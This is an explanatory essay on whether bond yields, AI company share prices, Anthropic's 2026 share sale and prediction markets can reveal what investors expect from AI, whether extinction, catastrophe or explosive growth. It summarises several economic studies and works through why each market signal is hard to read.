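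The first two yields don't show whether investors expect extinction or abundance. The last row is worse for forecasting, because investors who fear both extinction and a survivable catastrophe produce the same yield as investors who fear neither. Fear of a survivable catastrophe makes people want savings to fall back on, which lowers yields and can offset the rise caused by fear of extinction.

Long-term yields also respond too little to extinction risk to settle disagreements about its size. Spread over the 74 years from now to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would add about half a basis point (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points) to yields, and the AI experts' 3% would add about four. An eightfold disagreement would therefore change the yield by less than 0.04 percentage points, and ordinary economic news could easily move it by more.

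### Trading on the end of the world

A trader who is sure that yields are too low may still struggle to profit from it. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction within 30 years at 20% and everyone else puts it at zero. She can borrow 30-year bonds and sell them. If other investors soon come to agree with her, the bonds fall by 20% and she makes money. If they don't, she pays for years to keep the position open, and if extinction does happen, she dies before collecting anything. She is therefore betting on other investors' future opinions, and her clients might withdraw their money long before those opinions changed.

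An ordinary saver can act on the belief by borrowing and spending more, but lenders limit how much she can borrow. She also has an 80% chance of living to repay the debt, so even a fairly pessimistic person could sensibly keep saving for retirement. Pension funds and insurers buy many long-term bonds to match payments they have promised, whatever their managers think about AI.

These limits matter less for explosive growth, since a trader who bets on it correctly will be alive to enjoy the profit. But the profit would be worth less to her if everyone were rich, which also weakens her incentive to bet, though less than the prospect of catastrophe does.

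Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) responds to Chow and his co-authors with another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only produced more of today's goods, people would soon place little value on an extra dollar. But they might still badly want that dollar after becoming much richer if AI also produced new goods, such as a treatment that added 20 healthy years to their lives. Economists have built models in which new goods keep real yields flat or lower them despite fast growth.

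Companies' spending suggests different growth expectations from those Chow and his co-authors inferred from yields. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. It argues that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Its model implies high expected economic growth, with a lot of uncertainty. In March 2026, the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* still discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

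### What happened to yields when new models came out

The level of interest rates depends on government debt, central banks and much else. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) partly avoids this problem by looking at changes in yields around the release of new AI models. Its first version covered 15 release dates from five developers in 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan. Long-term yields typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi read this as a sign that investors had lowered their expectations of consumption growth or thought extinction and abundance less likely.

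The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields again fell by more than 0.1 points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall often began before the release, perhaps because outside experts sometimes get early access.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by picking random dates within each year 5,000 times and measuring the same changes. They also corrected for having tested many bonds. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039, meaning that random dates would produce a result at least that extreme about 4% of the time. For 30 days on either side, it was 0.132, which is not statistically significant. A second method, which compares releases with shifted yield data, gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.080 and 0.150.

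The pattern is clearer when the releases are sorted by whether they were good news for AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi judged this using Metaculus, a forecasting site where people predict when a general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier near the dates of 17 releases and later near the dates of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group (p = 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows), and the second group had no significant change.

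This is respectable but fragile evidence that AI news affects bond prices. More than half of the dates fall in 2025, so many of the six-week windows overlap. Dropping any single date leaves the results for the first group much the same, but dropping certain pairs or trios makes them statistically insignificant. The sorting also depends on forecasters who put no money at risk. Yields alone didn't show which releases were good news, so interpreting bond prices required a forecast, even though the original hope was to get a forecast from the prices.

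It is harder to tell what investors changed their minds about. If they had become more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of abundance, yields should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, each release would need to have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 percentage points.

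Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. The yearly chance could fall that far only if it had started at 2.93% or more, which compounds to at least a 59% chance of extinction or abundance within 30 years. Chow and his co-authors had concluded from the low yields of early 2023 that investors might think transformative AI unlikely in that time. The two results are hard to reconcile. Andrews and Farboodi accept that their estimates are surprisingly large and that their model makes implausible assumptions.

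They also test whether the chance of extinction or abundance explains all of the change in bond prices. Suppose an ordinary government bond costs 40 cents and an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day costs 50 cents. If investors begin to see a 20% chance that money will be worthless by then, the prices fall to 32 and 40 cents, and the first bond still costs 80% as much as the second. In the data, this ratio did change around releases, at least for bonds with about nine years or more to run. So something else must also have affected prices, possibly lower expected inflation.

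### Why good AI news might lower yields

Several economists offer explanations that don't require investors to expect slower growth. Ricardo Caballero suggests that an AI boom enriches people who save a large share of their wealth, and their extra savings push rates down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against an American default, which mostly didn't move around releases.

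Caleb Maresca's explanation is that if AI enriches the owners of risky assets while other people's wages fall, those other people want safe savings and bid up the price of bonds. In his model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca had used a different model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) to argue that expectations of transformative AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Reasonable assumptions can therefore lead to either higher or lower interest rates, and Maresca advises caution in using long-term yields to judge what markets expect from AI.

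Daniel Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), separated models that anyone can download from those that developers keep on their own servers. Yields fell around the closed releases, as in the original study, but rose around the open ones. They could have risen because investors fear that open models are more dangerous, or because investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely.

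A fall in yields could mean that investors fear extinction less or that they fear a survivable disaster more, and the two call for opposite responses from a regulator. This ambiguity is therefore a bigger problem for a regulator worried about catastrophe than for an economist studying growth.

### When fear makes AI shares more expensive

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) describes a case in which shares in AI companies rise, contrary to common sense, when investors become more worried about AI. The investors fear that AI will take their jobs and much of their income, so they buy AI shares as partial insurance. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents generated most of the rest. He warns in the preface of an error in a later result about blocking AI development, but the error doesn't affect the share prices below.

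In the model, a "singularity" has some chance of happening each year. It raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 75% of what it had. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to it. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%, so AI shares pay best when households need money most.

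Households can't buy enough AI shares to offset the whole loss, because founders and early investors own much of the valuable equity and because some of the companies that will profit don't exist yet. The table gives the price of a share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
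| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the chance of a harmful singularity rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, AI shares become about two and a half times as expensive. High prices would then reflect greater perceived danger from AI rather than confidence in it.

Extinction has the opposite effect, because nobody is left to receive the dividends. Each kind of share costs nearly the same in the third and fifth rows, even though investors see no chance of extinction in one and put it at 0.2% a year, or about 6% over 30 years, in the other. Share prices would therefore be almost useless for telling whether investors feared losing their jobs or dying.

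Chen's mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen roughly 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, which fits Chen's model but also fits ordinary optimism about technology profits. The chipmaker Nvidia's share price didn't move unusually around most of the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

The argument also covers only harms that come with commercial success. If an AI agent shut down hospitals across a country and the government responded by banning similar systems, AI shares would probably collapse along with the rest of the market. They would be terrible insurance against such an event, so fear of it should lower their price. An AI share's price reflects both kinds of fear as well as expected profits, and nobody outside the market can tell how much each contributes.

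### A $1.5 trillion company that warns of extinction

Anthropic is an extreme example. Its October 2026 prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus also says that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

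Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). They closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), raising the company's value to about $1.75 trillion.

An investor who fully shared Amodei's fears could still buy Anthropic shares, because extinction would wipe out every other investment too. Suppose an Anthropic share and a government bond would each be worth $100 in ten years if humanity survived. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of each to $90, so it gives nobody a reason to swap one for the other. Andrews and Farboodi used the same cancellation to compare two bonds. The investor might even prefer the shares as a way to share in the profits if things went well.

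The valuation could in principle reveal more about disasters that people survive but Anthropic doesn't, but an observer would need to know what the company would be worth without the danger. Investors who see no danger and expect it to be worth $1.75 trillion would pay the same as investors who see a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise expect $1.94 trillion. The shares rose 17% in one day without any obvious change in the odds of catastrophe, while a 10% chance of losing everything would lower the price by only 10%.

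Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so the share price, like the price of a capped insurance policy, leaves out most of the harm a government would care about.

The warning itself is no better as a forecast. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding anything. In Anthropic's prospectus, these risks fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Beforehand, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the possibility of ending civilisation. A lawyer has good reason to include that risk whether its probability is 0.01% or 20%.

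### Event contracts on AI

A contract on a specific event avoids much of this guesswork. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. A contract on extinction can't reveal its probability, for reasons already given, so the useful contracts concern earlier or smaller events.

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026) and a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026).

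Neither contract is about a catastrophe. A company might pause training because a model had done something alarming, its managers were being cautious, or it needed its computers elsewhere. Suppose traders think there is a 1% chance of a serious accident that would force a pause, and a 39.4% chance of a pause if there is no accident. A contract that pays $1 if the company pauses should trade at 40 cents. If the chance of an accident doubles to 2%, the price rises only to 40.6 cents.

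The wording of a contract also matters. "Pauses AI training" could mean stopping all training or postponing one large model, and a company might keep either secret. A bubble has no official end date, so a contract on one needs a stand-in, such as a specified fall in certain share prices. A 6-cent contract is also in the price range where traders on Kalshi have tended to overpay.

24/7 Wall St. argued that the 6% figure carried weight because traders had real money at risk, but the strength of that argument depends on how much money. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted only $319,365 of trading by early November, although it concerned one of the most eagerly awaited share sales in the world. The favourite range, $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, stood at about 66%. Buying "Yes" on all seven ranges would have cost about $1.12 for a return of at most $1. If traders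 leave a 12-cent discrepancy in a question that will be settled within weeks, prices for rare AI accidents are unlikely to be accurate to the nearest percentage point.

The valuation question also shows how much the detailed rules can matter, since the winners would depend on which price the rules used and how they counted the shares. The sale price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, on the border between two of the ranges, and the first day's closing price put it near $1.75 trillion, on the border between the next two.

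Metaculus has longer-range questions, with more careful definitions. Its question on general AI requires a single system to pass an adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), show general robotic ability and do well on a set of knowledge tests. More than 1,900 people have made forecasts. Another popular question is whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the forecast has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023.

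Far fewer people forecast what such systems would do to the world. According to Andrews and Farboodi, by June 2026, 344 people had answered a Metaculus question on how long superintelligence would take to follow a weaker form of general AI, and 144 had answered one on when the world economy would first grow by more than 30% in a year. Both questions are about the speed of change, and a fast transition could be wonderful or disastrous. A government that knew exactly when powerful AI would arrive would still have to estimate how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.
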